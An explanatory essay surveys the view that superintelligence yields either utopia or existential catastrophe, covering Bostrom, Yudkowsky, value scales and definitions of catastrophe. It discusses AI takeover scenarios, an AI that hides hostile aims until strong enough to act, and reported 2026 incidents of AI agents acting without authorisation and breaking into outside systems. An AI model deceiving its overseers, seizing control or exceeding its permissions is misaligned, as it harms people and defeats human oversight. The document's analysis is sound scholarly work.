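# Utopia or catastrophe: the two-outcome view of superintelligence

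## How the two-outcome picture of superintelligence arose

The two-outcome view of superintelligence holds that AI systems far more capable than any human will bring about either a near-ideal future or an existential catastrophe, with few lasting outcomes in between. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. The view took shape in the early 2000s in the work of a few writers on the long-term future, chiefly the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it reached a wide audience around 2015. People planning for advanced AI can focus almost entirely on avoiding catastrophe if all the futures that avoid it are about equally good, but improving those futures is a separate task if they differ greatly in quality.

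### Basic concepts

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including scientific discovery, sound judgement and dealing with other people. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good at only one game. The scientific community achieves things that no individual can, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely joined to count as a single intellect.

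Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers, or humanity, intend. Yudkowsky and Bostrom at first called this "friendliness". Alignment is needed because a machine need not share human motives. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe how each round of improvement would reveal more that the machines could improve, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. Bostrom thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than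 years.

A singleton is a single decision-making agency, human or AI, with no effective rival in the world. A fast intelligence explosion could produce one, because whoever started it first might gain a lead that nobody else could close. Bostrom did not use the word in his 2003 paper, but he wrote that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it.

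Together these ideas suggest two possible outcomes. An intelligence explosion produces a singleton, the singleton's goals decide the future, and those goals either favour human beings or do not. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, since a goal can favour some people over others, or favour everyone according to a mistaken idea of what is good for them.

### Friendly AI, 2001 to 2008

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out at near-book length how to build an AI that would benefit people. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it. Yudkowsky wrote that success could have arbitrarily large good consequences and failure arbitrarily large bad ones, and that both grow the further ahead one looks.

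He called the good outcome "apotheosis", the best world that the laws of physics and individual rights allow, with endless life and endless growth in mind and character. He expected a friendly superintelligence to bring it about by becoming what he called a Sysop, in effect a singleton, which would act as a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System. The Sysop would step in only when one person tried to abuse another. Everyone alive could choose to stay on Earth or move their mind onto a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System to live on.

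Yudkowsky described the bad outcome as "a total loss for humanity". He wrote that an unfriendly superhuman AI on the internet would definitely mean such a loss, and that one in a locked basement with only a text terminal probably would. He was less certain of the loss in the second case but treated it as equally large. He also warned against rejecting a known 20% existential risk in favor of a gamble with a 95% chance of a 90% risk and an alleged 5% chance of no risk. The arithmetic is right, since the gamble's overall risk is about 85%, but it leaves out outcomes that are partly bad.

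Yudkowsky considered intermediate worlds. In one, AIs of roughly human ability take jobs in the existing economy, and a friendly AI working on nanotechnology might build defences and refuse to build weapons. He doubted that this world could last. He remarked in a footnote that a human-level AI with a sufficiently powerful computer is already a superintelligence. He was working through the scenario only because other people kept proposing it.

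Yudkowsky took another intermediate world from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in many independent communities. In his version, every AI that becomes superhuman founds such a community under its own definition of friendliness. He objected that one of these AIs would sooner or later be an aggressor and take over everyone not already behind impregnable defences. If defence beats attack, however, a cruel ruling class in one community could torture trillions of victims and no outsider could stop it. He thought that either attack or defence could prove stronger.

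The second of these possibilities, in which many good communities and a few terrible ones are all secure behind perfect defences, deserves more attention than Yudkowsky gave it, because it would be a lasting mixed future. He used it to argue that a friendly AI would choose to become a Sysop. That argument concerns what a well-designed AI would prefer, so it is not evidence that the mixed world is improbable if nobody builds such an AI first. He also allowed that all of these speculations might be fundamentally wrong.

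Yudkowsky continued to pair great benefit with great danger. In the title of his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), he called AI both a positive and a negative factor in global risk. By 2013 he was describing the task of building a friendly AI as pass-fail.

### Bostrom's statements of 2003 and 2014

The good outcome Bostrom described in 2003 was close to Yudkowsky's. He wrote that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could also offer people an indefinite lifespan and greatly enlarge their intellectual and emotional capacities. In the bad outcome, the paperclip maker converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories.

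Bostrom named two cases that fit neither description. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Or it might produce a "false utopia", a state that people now would judge desirable but in which humanity had irreversibly lost things essential to its flourishing. He discussed both as risks, alongside the paperclip example, which fits the definition of existential risk he had given a year earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described the "unprecedented opportunities and risks" of technologies such as machine intelligence, and counted the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential as an existential disaster even where people survive. Under so wide a definition, a false utopia can count as a catastrophe, which leaves fewer outcomes between utopia and catastrophe.

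The range of outcomes between utopia and catastrophe also shrinks at the upper end. Bostrom argued that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life, so making sure everyone receives something matters more than how the benefits are divided. A world in which a handful of people own almost everything could then still count as a success. Whether it should count as one depends on what the owners do with the rest, which he left open.

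In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. An agent whose top goal is X will not turn itself into an agent that wants Y, because the change would make X less likely. But this reasoning applies to any goal, so a superintelligence with a half-right goal would protect it just as firmly, and the result would be an intermediate future that the superintelligence keeps in place.

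His book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, turned these sketches into a long argument. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) describes possible outcomes ranging from the end of poverty and disease to human extinction within the century. Bostrom argued that catastrophe was the likely result unless people took great care over the design. He combined two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore compete with people for the resources they need to live. Even a well-meant instruction could go wrong.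 Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep humans safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

The book also gave the singleton a mechanism. Bostrom treated the growth of a system's intelligence as depending on a ratio:

*optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first, human developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Unless the difficulty rises just as quickly, growth accelerates, and one project might pull so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale.

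Brundage reports three doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity and end up about as smart as humans, with quicker access to more knowledge. Although none of the three was arguing about how good the future would be, Hanson's objection bears on that question, because without a dominant project no single set of goals decides the future, and systems with different owners and aims would have to share it.

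Bostrom's wording leaves more room for outcomes between the extremes than his reputation suggests. Summing up expert opinion early in the book, he wrote that "a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance of occurring", and he gave extremely good outcomes and human extinction as examples. He argues later in the book that catastrophe is the default outcome if people fail to take enough care.

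### The popular version

Tim Urban, the author of the blog Wait But Why, brought these ideas to general readers in a two-part essay in 2015. He asked them to picture every species walking along a balance beam. So far 99.9% of species have fallen off into extinction, which Urban, following Bostrom, called an attractor state, meaning a condition that species keep falling into and never leave. Superintelligence would open the other side of the beam, where a species becomes immortal. This is an attractor state too, because a species that had conquered mortality and chance could never die out. Urban concluded that superintelligence would probably knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other, and he credited Bostrom with the view that all potential outcomes fall into two broad categories.

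Urban was less categorical elsewhere in the essay. He wrote that who controlled a superintelligence, and their motives, would determine whether it was a wonderful development, a terrible one "or something in between". He also cited a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts about the effects of human-level AI. The average respondent gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, and 17% to a roughly neutral one. Urban took the low neutral figure as a sign that AI would be a huge deal, and guessed that it would be even lower for superintelligence. But the survey figures do not show that respondents expected only extremes. His summary combines "good" with "extremely good" and "bad" with "extremely bad", so moderate outcomes may make up much of both totals.

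The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short version of the picture in Cambridge in October 2016, at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. Just before that, he had mentioned economic disruption, autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many. A world could suffer all of these serious harms without AI being the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but the line that newspapers repeated leaves out that possibility.

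### Four families of scenario

Bostrom's fullest early account of the future is *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which he circulated in draft in 2007. It sorts the possibilities into four groups, compared with two in Urban's beam metaphor:

| Family | What happens | Over very long periods |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no meaningful successor | The cumulative probability can only rise |
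| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers, again and again | Grows ever less likely |
| Plateau | Technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level | Grows less likely, but lasts better than recurrent collapse |
| Posthumanity | Technology or wealth radically changes the human condition | The cumulative probability can only rise, though a civilisation might slip back |

The right-hand column contains an argument for something like the balance beam. In recurrent collapse, if each cycle has a fixed chance *p* of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to posthumanity, the probability that the pattern survives *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that probability is below 1% after 500 cycles. The pattern can go on for ever only if the chance of it ending in each cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

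Bostrom found the possible explanations for a permanent plateau weak. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to it, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. But he allowed that a very stable political system, with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, might choose to preserve the status quo.

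So over long enough periods, futures in the two middle families tend to end up in one of the outer two. Bostrom, however, was sorting futures by their level of technological and economic development. He cautioned against calling technological development "progress", because greater capability does not by definition make things go better. A population above one trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years is enough to pass his test for a posthuman condition, and neither guarantees that anyone's life is worth much. The argument supports the conclusion that humanity will probably either die out or change beyond recognition, but it gives little indication of how good the changed condition would be. Urban's image has the same gap, because a species can be safe from extinction forever and still live badly, or only tolerably well.

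A two-peaked forecast about survival does not imply a two-peaked forecast about how good the future will be. That would also require showing that nearly all futures in which humanity survives are close to the best possible, or that the disappointing ones are bad enough to count as catastrophes. Without such an argument, the two-outcome view may have left out middling futures rather than shown that they are unlikely.

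## What "bimodal", "utopia" and "catastrophe" mean

A forecast of how good the future will be needs a scale for comparing possible futures, and the two-outcome view also needs definitions of "utopia" and "catastrophe". Writers use quite different scales and definitions, and some of these sort futures into two groups almost automatically, whatever one believes about AI.

### Bimodality and Dichotomy

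A probability distribution is bimodal if it has two peaks with little probability between them. Here, the distribution is over how valuable the future will be. On the two-outcome view, one peak is near zero, where humanity achieves almost nothing of value, and the other is near the best that humanity could achieve.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) defines this claim precisely and calls it Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever actions people take, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution over possible futures.

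Because the quantity is a difference, happy aliens who would exist anyway do not raise it. Both peaks must hold a significant share of the probability, so someone who is practically certain of disaster does not believe in Dichotomy. The words about actions make the claim much stronger, because even if the distribution has two peaks today, Dichotomy is false if some treaty or policy could make a middling future likely.

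Bostrom had stated the idea informally in 2013, in a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had argued that people might improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophes. In a passage quoted by MacAskill and Assadi, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many plausible scenarios vary continuously in quality. He gave only a brief reason for thinking that scenarios do divide this way, which was that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best one over time.

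Sorting futures into two categories does not make their distribution bimodal. Suppose the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the distribution has no peaks. Someone who calls everything below 10 a catastrophe will report a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding it, which sounds like a two-outcome forecast. If they move the line to 50, both chances become 50%.

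### How to measure the value of a future

Numbers such as 10 and 50 need a meaning, and decision theorists commonly supply one with gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50-50 gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. More generally, suppose that Y for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of X and extinction otherwise. Then:

*value of Y = p × value of X*

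Extinction is the zero point of this scale. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the same zero in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), where she equates the value of humanity's future with the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

The gamble measure shows how much a judgement about utopia commits someone to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. They report the intuition that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be worth more than a guarantee of this utopia. That intuition implies only that the common-sense utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future. Someone who thinks it has more than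 90% of that value must also turn down a gamble with a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction, which is harder to be sure about.

In the strict sense, "utopia" means a near-best future, one that achieves most of the value of the best feasible future. An intermediate outcome is a lasting future that is clearly better than extinction but clearly worse than a near-best one. Which futures fit these definitions depends heavily on how a future's value grows with its size.

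A civilisation from Earth could reach roughly 10²² star systems. Suppose humanity builds a flourishing civilisation around one of them and never settles another, while the best feasible future would fill every system with a civilisation just as good. On a linear scale, where twice as much of a good thing is twice as good, the single-system civilisation has 1/10²² of the value of the best future. By the gamble measure, having the single-system civilisation for certain is no better than a 1 in 10²² chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

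On a bounded scale, extra amounts count for less as value nears a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi write such a scale as *V = f(total wellbeing)*, where *f* always rises but never passes an upper limit, as with the function tanh. Suppose *V* = tanh(2*n*), where *n* is the number of flourishing star systems and the ceiling is 1. One system then scores 0.96. Someone who values futures this way would accept at most about a 4% risk of extinction to gain all the other systems.

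| Future | Linear scale | Bounded scale, tanh(2*n*) | For people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the near future | 0 | 0 | Early death |
| One star system | 10⁻²² | 0.96 | Could be excellent |
| Half of all reachable systems | 0.5 | Almost exactly 1 | Could be excellent |
| All reachable systems | 1 | Almost exactly 1 | Could be excellent |

The half-settled universe is an intermediate outcome on the linear scale and a near-best one on the bounded scale. The bounded scale puts all three surviving futures close to the maximum value, with a gap between them and extinction, but only because value levels off after a small number of star systems. If *V* = tanh(*n*/10¹²) instead, a civilisation with one star system scores a trillionth and is again nearly worthless.

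The last column instead judges outcomes by how they affect people alive today. Bostrom noticed in 2002 how much this standard could change the classification. If "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster, because almost all of those people would have died first. He did not try to settle whether the word should be read that way. On that reading, a delay of decades can matter more than losing most of the reachable universe, since a single star system has room for everyone alive today to live a long and happy life.

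### Definitions of existential catastrophe

In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. In a shriek, a posthuman world is confined to an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything that people value.

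A badly programmed superintelligence appears in his list as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and imposes its faulty goals on a posthuman world. The same technical failure could therefore end in extinction or in a world that survives but has little value.

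In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced these names with four classes defined in relation to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. The older names match the new classes only roughly.

| Class | What happens | Nearest terms of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
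| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Shriek, some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently | Some whimpers |

Many futures that most people would call mediocre, or even good, fall into these classes. Bostrom calculates that if Earth sustained a population of one billion for a billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ human lives, and he thinks they could be considerably better than today's average. Even if all those lives were happy, this future would be an existential catastrophe if technology permanently levelled off far below maturity.

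Flawed realisation is broader still. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" to mean that the future realises only a small part of the value it could have had. One of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines without conscious experience, which many people would agree is a disaster. But he also includes futures with vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been, or that are very happy but live in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient.

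He assumes for simplicity that two similar lives have twice the value of one. On that assumption, a technologically mature civilisation that stays for ever in one star system when it could reach 10²² of them is dismally flawed, and therefore an existential catastrophe. On the bounded scale with a low ceiling, the same civilisation is near-best, so two people who agree on every fact about that future could still disagree about whether it is a utopia or a catastrophe.

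Bostrom acknowledges that his classes depend partly on value judgements. Extinction and stagnation can be recognised from the facts, but identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires judging what is valuable. He also allows for moral uncertainty, counting a prospect as an existential risk if people know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be terrible, even if it would in fact be fine.

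Bostrom calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", so every future is by definition either a catastrophe or OK. Part of the two-way split comes from these definitions, because the catastrophe class includes false utopias and much else from the lower middle of the distribution. OK futures may still differ greatly in value. If a "small part" of the possible value means less than 10%, and a near-best future achieves at least 90%, then a future that achieves at least 10% but less than 90% is OK without being near-best.

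Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, objected that humanity's potential can shrink by degrees. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves develops a definition of the same kind. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

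*(expected value before the event − expected value given the event) ÷ expected value before the event > α*

Extinction again has value zero, and α stands for a "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Bostrom compares a future with what humanity could have achieved, whereas the expected-value definitions compare it with what people had reason to expect. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and the world becomes locked into one worth 10. If the expected value beforehand was 40, the loss is 75%, which is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. If the expected value was only 12, the loss is about 17%, which is not a catastrophe at either threshold. For Bostrom, a permanent future worth 10 out of 100 would plausibly be dismally flawed in both cases.

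Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe, and give the origin of life as a probable example. They argue that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because he measures losses from the most optimistic potential. A civilisation that never had much chance of a splendid future could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe even if nothing went worse than it expected.

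### Three test cases

**A permanent tyranny.** Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. Under Bostrom's definition it is the start of the regime, which seems right.

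His definition has more trouble if a slight chance of escape remains. Calling the takeover a catastrophe looks odd if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent. Not calling it one also seems wrong, since people have nearly as much reason to prevent it as they would if escape were impossible. Greaves shows that defining "potential" as the best future still possible does not help, because even a 1% chance of escape would leave that potential intact. Under the expected-value definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it destroys most of the expected value, and if humanity later loses its remaining chance of escape, that is a second catastrophe.

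Greaves considers a case in which only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made it permanent, and the public finds out later. The discovery would sharply lower the public's estimate of how good the future will be, so a definition based on how learning of an event changes people's estimates would count the discovery as a catastrophe. She prefers a definition based on what the event would cause. Finding out about the lock-in does not cause it, so only the takeover counts as a catastrophe.

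However, permanent rule by one person does not determine how good the future will be. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a dictator who could never be removed might want to maximise what is good, maximise what is bad, or do anything in between. When people condemn tyranny, they usually assume that most people under it live badly.

**Humans preserved by an AI that takes everything else.** MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. They call this an existential catastrophe because they stipulate that the resulting future has near-zero value. Suppose instead that ten billion people live long and happy lives on Earth while the AI fills the rest of the reachable universe with things of no value. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, this isn't one. On a linear scale, almost all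 possible value has been lost. On a bounded scale with a low enough ceiling, the outcome is close to utopia.

If the AI takes everything else, the universe could end up almost worthless or excellent, so the verdict also depends on what the AI does with it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written at the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, humans could replace themselves with intelligent machines without an existential catastrophe, unless the new beings' quality of life turned out to be far worse. Greaves goes further, arguing that even if an AI without feelings took over and humans died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI then created large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

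MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, by reducing cultural and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. A 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. If the future would otherwise have been the best feasible one, it would still be near-best, at 95% of that value.

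On the linear scale, even 5% of the best future is worth as much as 5 × 10²⁰ flourishing star systems. Losses of this size can also accumulate. If fourteen separate decisions each reduced the value of the future by 5%, about 49% of the original value would remain (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), although no single decision would meet even the 50% threshold for a catastrophe.

### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction has value zero on the gamble measure, so futures worse than extinction have negative values, which the same kind of gamble can measure. If a 50-50 gamble between a future worse than extinction and one better than it is exactly as good as certain extinction, the first future is as bad as the second is good.

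In 2002 Bostrom considered a human mind that is copied onto a computer and then improves itself until it can shape the world around its own selfish preferences. He wrote that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless". MacAskill and Assadi describe a more extreme case, "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

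They use the infernotopia to test whether badness levels off with size, as goodness does on a bounded scale. A decision-maker can let the infernotopia happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is better only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, which reverses the two probabilities, but correcting this doesn't change its point. A hell ten times larger seems many times worse, even to people who doubt that a paradise ten times larger would be many times better. A value scale might therefore have an upper limit but no lower limit.

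Futures with negative value form a third region of the distribution, besides the clusters near zero and near the top. They don't have to cluster around any one value. If they have substantial probability, the two-peak picture is wrong even if nothing lies between extinction and utopia.

The usual definitions obscure the differences between extinction and outcomes worse than extinction. If the expected value of the future is 40, extinction loses 100% of it, and a future worth −40 loses 200%. Both are existential catastrophes, although the second is as far below extinction as the original expectation was above it. Grouping them together can also mislead people about what to prevent. Bostrom observes that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Painless extinction that prevented an otherwise certain infernotopia would be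 an example.

Greaves also describes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and leaves no successors, and life returns to normal after 2200. This could lose as much value as extinction would, but it does not permanently damage civilisation's prospects, so she considers adding to the definition that the damage must be permanent. She also notes that premature extinction may not be bad at all on views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering. If so, someone with such a view needs a benchmark for catastrophe other than the value lost in extinction.

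### Why "p(doom)" figures are hard to compare

People who discuss AI risk often give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will lead to disaster. The term has no agreed definition, and the more formal vocabulary is not much more consistent. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that the literature uses "existential risk" more often for human extinction than for the wider class of risks Bostrom defined.

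The difference can be large even for one person with one set of beliefs. Consider someone who assigns these probabilities to the results of building superintelligence:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing of value replaces them | 5% |
| Humans die out and machines with very good lives replace them | 5% |
| Humans survive, but an AI takes everything else and wastes it | 10% |
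| A permanent and miserable tyranny | 10% |
| An intermediate outcome | 25% |
| A near-best future with humans in it | 45% |

If "doom" means human extinction, this person's p(doom) is 10%. If it means existential catastrophe on a linear scale, the figure is 25%, because that definition excludes the good machine civilisation and includes the wasted universe and the tyranny. If it also includes intermediate outcomes, the figure is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that people who agree about everything except the meaning of "doom" could give figures that differ fivefold. Two people who both say 20% might also fear different things, one extinction and the other a lasting dictatorship.

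Published estimates are ambiguous in the same way. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and in 2013 he described 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question. Both figures include bad futures in which people survive and disasters not caused by AI, so neither is the probability that AI will kill everyone. Estimates also depend on the period they cover and on whether they assume that somebody builds superintelligence. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, could report either 20% or 10% for the same danger.

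## The argument that alignment either succeeds or fails completely

Definitions partly explain the division between utopia and catastrophe, but Yudkowsky also argued that superintelligence itself would make middling futures rare. He put the argument most compactly in a 2013 comment on the Beckstead essay that Bostrom had answered. He wrote that in his own model the future is "just a pass-fail test" on building a stable, self-improving AI with the right kind of goal before some event permanently prevents anyone from doing so. He mainly feared that somebody would build an unfriendly self-improving AI first, though he also mentioned a war fought with nanotechnology.

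The right kind of goal, for Yudkowsky, was to work out and pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. He gave seven claims in support of his model:

| Yudkowsky's claim | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently advanced self-improving mind keeps its goals, so nobody can correct mistakes after that point | One event decides the outcome |
| A superintelligent singleton can undo any bad situation it inherits, so little matters beforehand except whether its goal is good enough | One event decides the outcome |
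| Value falls very fast if the goal is not good enough, and the errors that people imagine leading to flawed utopias would in fact kill everyone | Failure is total |
| All goals that are good enough lead to roughly equally good results in expectation | Success is complete |
| A friendly superintelligence removes the other existential risks | Success lasts |
| Friendly AI is very hard to build compared with the effort going into it | Failure is likely |
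| Well-intentioned builders, or the right country winning a race, do not make an AI friendly | Failure is technical, not political |

The claims about difficulty and good intentions concern how likely failure is, so someone could reject both and still expect only two outcomes. The rest of the argument needs four premises:

1. One system or event decides the outcome, with no second try.
2. Small errors in an AI's values remove almost all of the future's worth.
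3. A misaligned AI leaves humans nothing.
4. An aligned superintelligence settles every other problem.

### One decisive event

If an AI system improves itself until nobody can overpower it, and keeps the goal it had at that point, its makers have one chance to get the goal right. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here they would be unable to correct the system after the first serious one. Experience with weaker systems would help only if stronger ones behaved the same way.

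In the online essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, Lovre expects a future more like the present, in which many parties, including individual humans, compromise with one another. Lovre gives several reasons. By the time a superintelligence can develop useful nanotechnology, weaker AIs will already have changed the world, probably making it more resilient. Intelligence is also "jagged", so an AI could be a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman in other ways. Trade with AIs may be easier than people often suppose. Finally, alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it for anything as ambitious as Yudkowsky's goal.

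Lovre calls this list "quick and dirty" and gives no probabilities. The point about jagged intelligence could also support the opposite conclusion, because an AI that was poor at most things might still be superhuman at hacking or designing viruses. Gradual development is a stronger objection, because developers get more than one try if faults in AI systems show up while people can still switch the systems off.

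The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also started out optimistic, because developers will obviously try to make AI systems that do what they want. He then asked whether the arguments for disaster are good enough to overturn that optimism. One of the two main arguments he considered is that nobody can tell in advance whether an AI is trying to do the right thing or trying to kill people, because an AI that aimed to kill people would behave well until it was strong enough to do so.

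Events in 2026 provide some evidence against this argument. AI agents from more than one developer acted without authorisation, in some cases breaking into outside organisations' computer systems. These were failures of control, but as far as anyone has reported, they were partial and recoverable. People discovered the incidents, contained the agents and paused some of the work that had led to them. An AI system can therefore pursue something its developers did not intend without deciding the whole future.

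This evidence may not carry over to stronger systems. The agents of 2026 could not prevent people from stopping them, but a much more capable system might. People can also study only the failures they survive, so their record would contain only recoverable failures even if an unrecoverable one was coming.

The premise also depends on a single system ending up in charge. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008 in a series of essays that included "Singletons Rule OK" and "Hard Takeoff". Beckstead took up Hanson's side in his answer to the 2013 comment. He accepted that some dangers, such as extinction, have sharp thresholds. But he thought Hanson's scenario and other decentralised arrangements, with markets or democracies, were plausible, and that the quality of the future might vary more continuously under them.

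Suppose agents with good values control a share *s* of all reachable resources and use it well, while everyone else produces nothing of value. On a linear scale, the future then has a fraction *s* of the maximum value, so a share of 30% gives an intermediate outcome.

But having many AIs in charge does not guarantee that *s* is above zero. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a world shared by AIs that want to maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies. They might trade peacefully with one another and still leave no room for humans. Carlsmith concludes that those who hold good values need enough power to protect those values, though they do not need to rule everything.

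Whether humans would keep any such power depends partly on trade. Carlsmith explains that Yudkowsky assumes AIs will be so much stronger than people that we will have almost nothing to offer them. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay compares the arrival of AIs to population growth. Each person has a smaller share of power on an Earth with eight billion people than on one with 800 million, but is not obviously worse off. The comparison is fair if AIs are roughly as capable as humans and join the same economy, but it is much less reassuring if they can do everything humans do at a lower cost.

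AI systems might also have no drive to take control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes a system that consistently maximises something from one that tends to bring something about. An ordinary thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, whereas a system that maximised that outcome might buy up research laboratories and build a mining empire to make sure of it. Grace thinks customers would often prefer something closer to the thermostat, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. She imagines AI systems that plan shrewdly to make Walmart profitable but never consider manipulating everybody's brains to do so.

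Some people expect AI systems to turn themselves into consistent maximisers, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Grace doubts that this would always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

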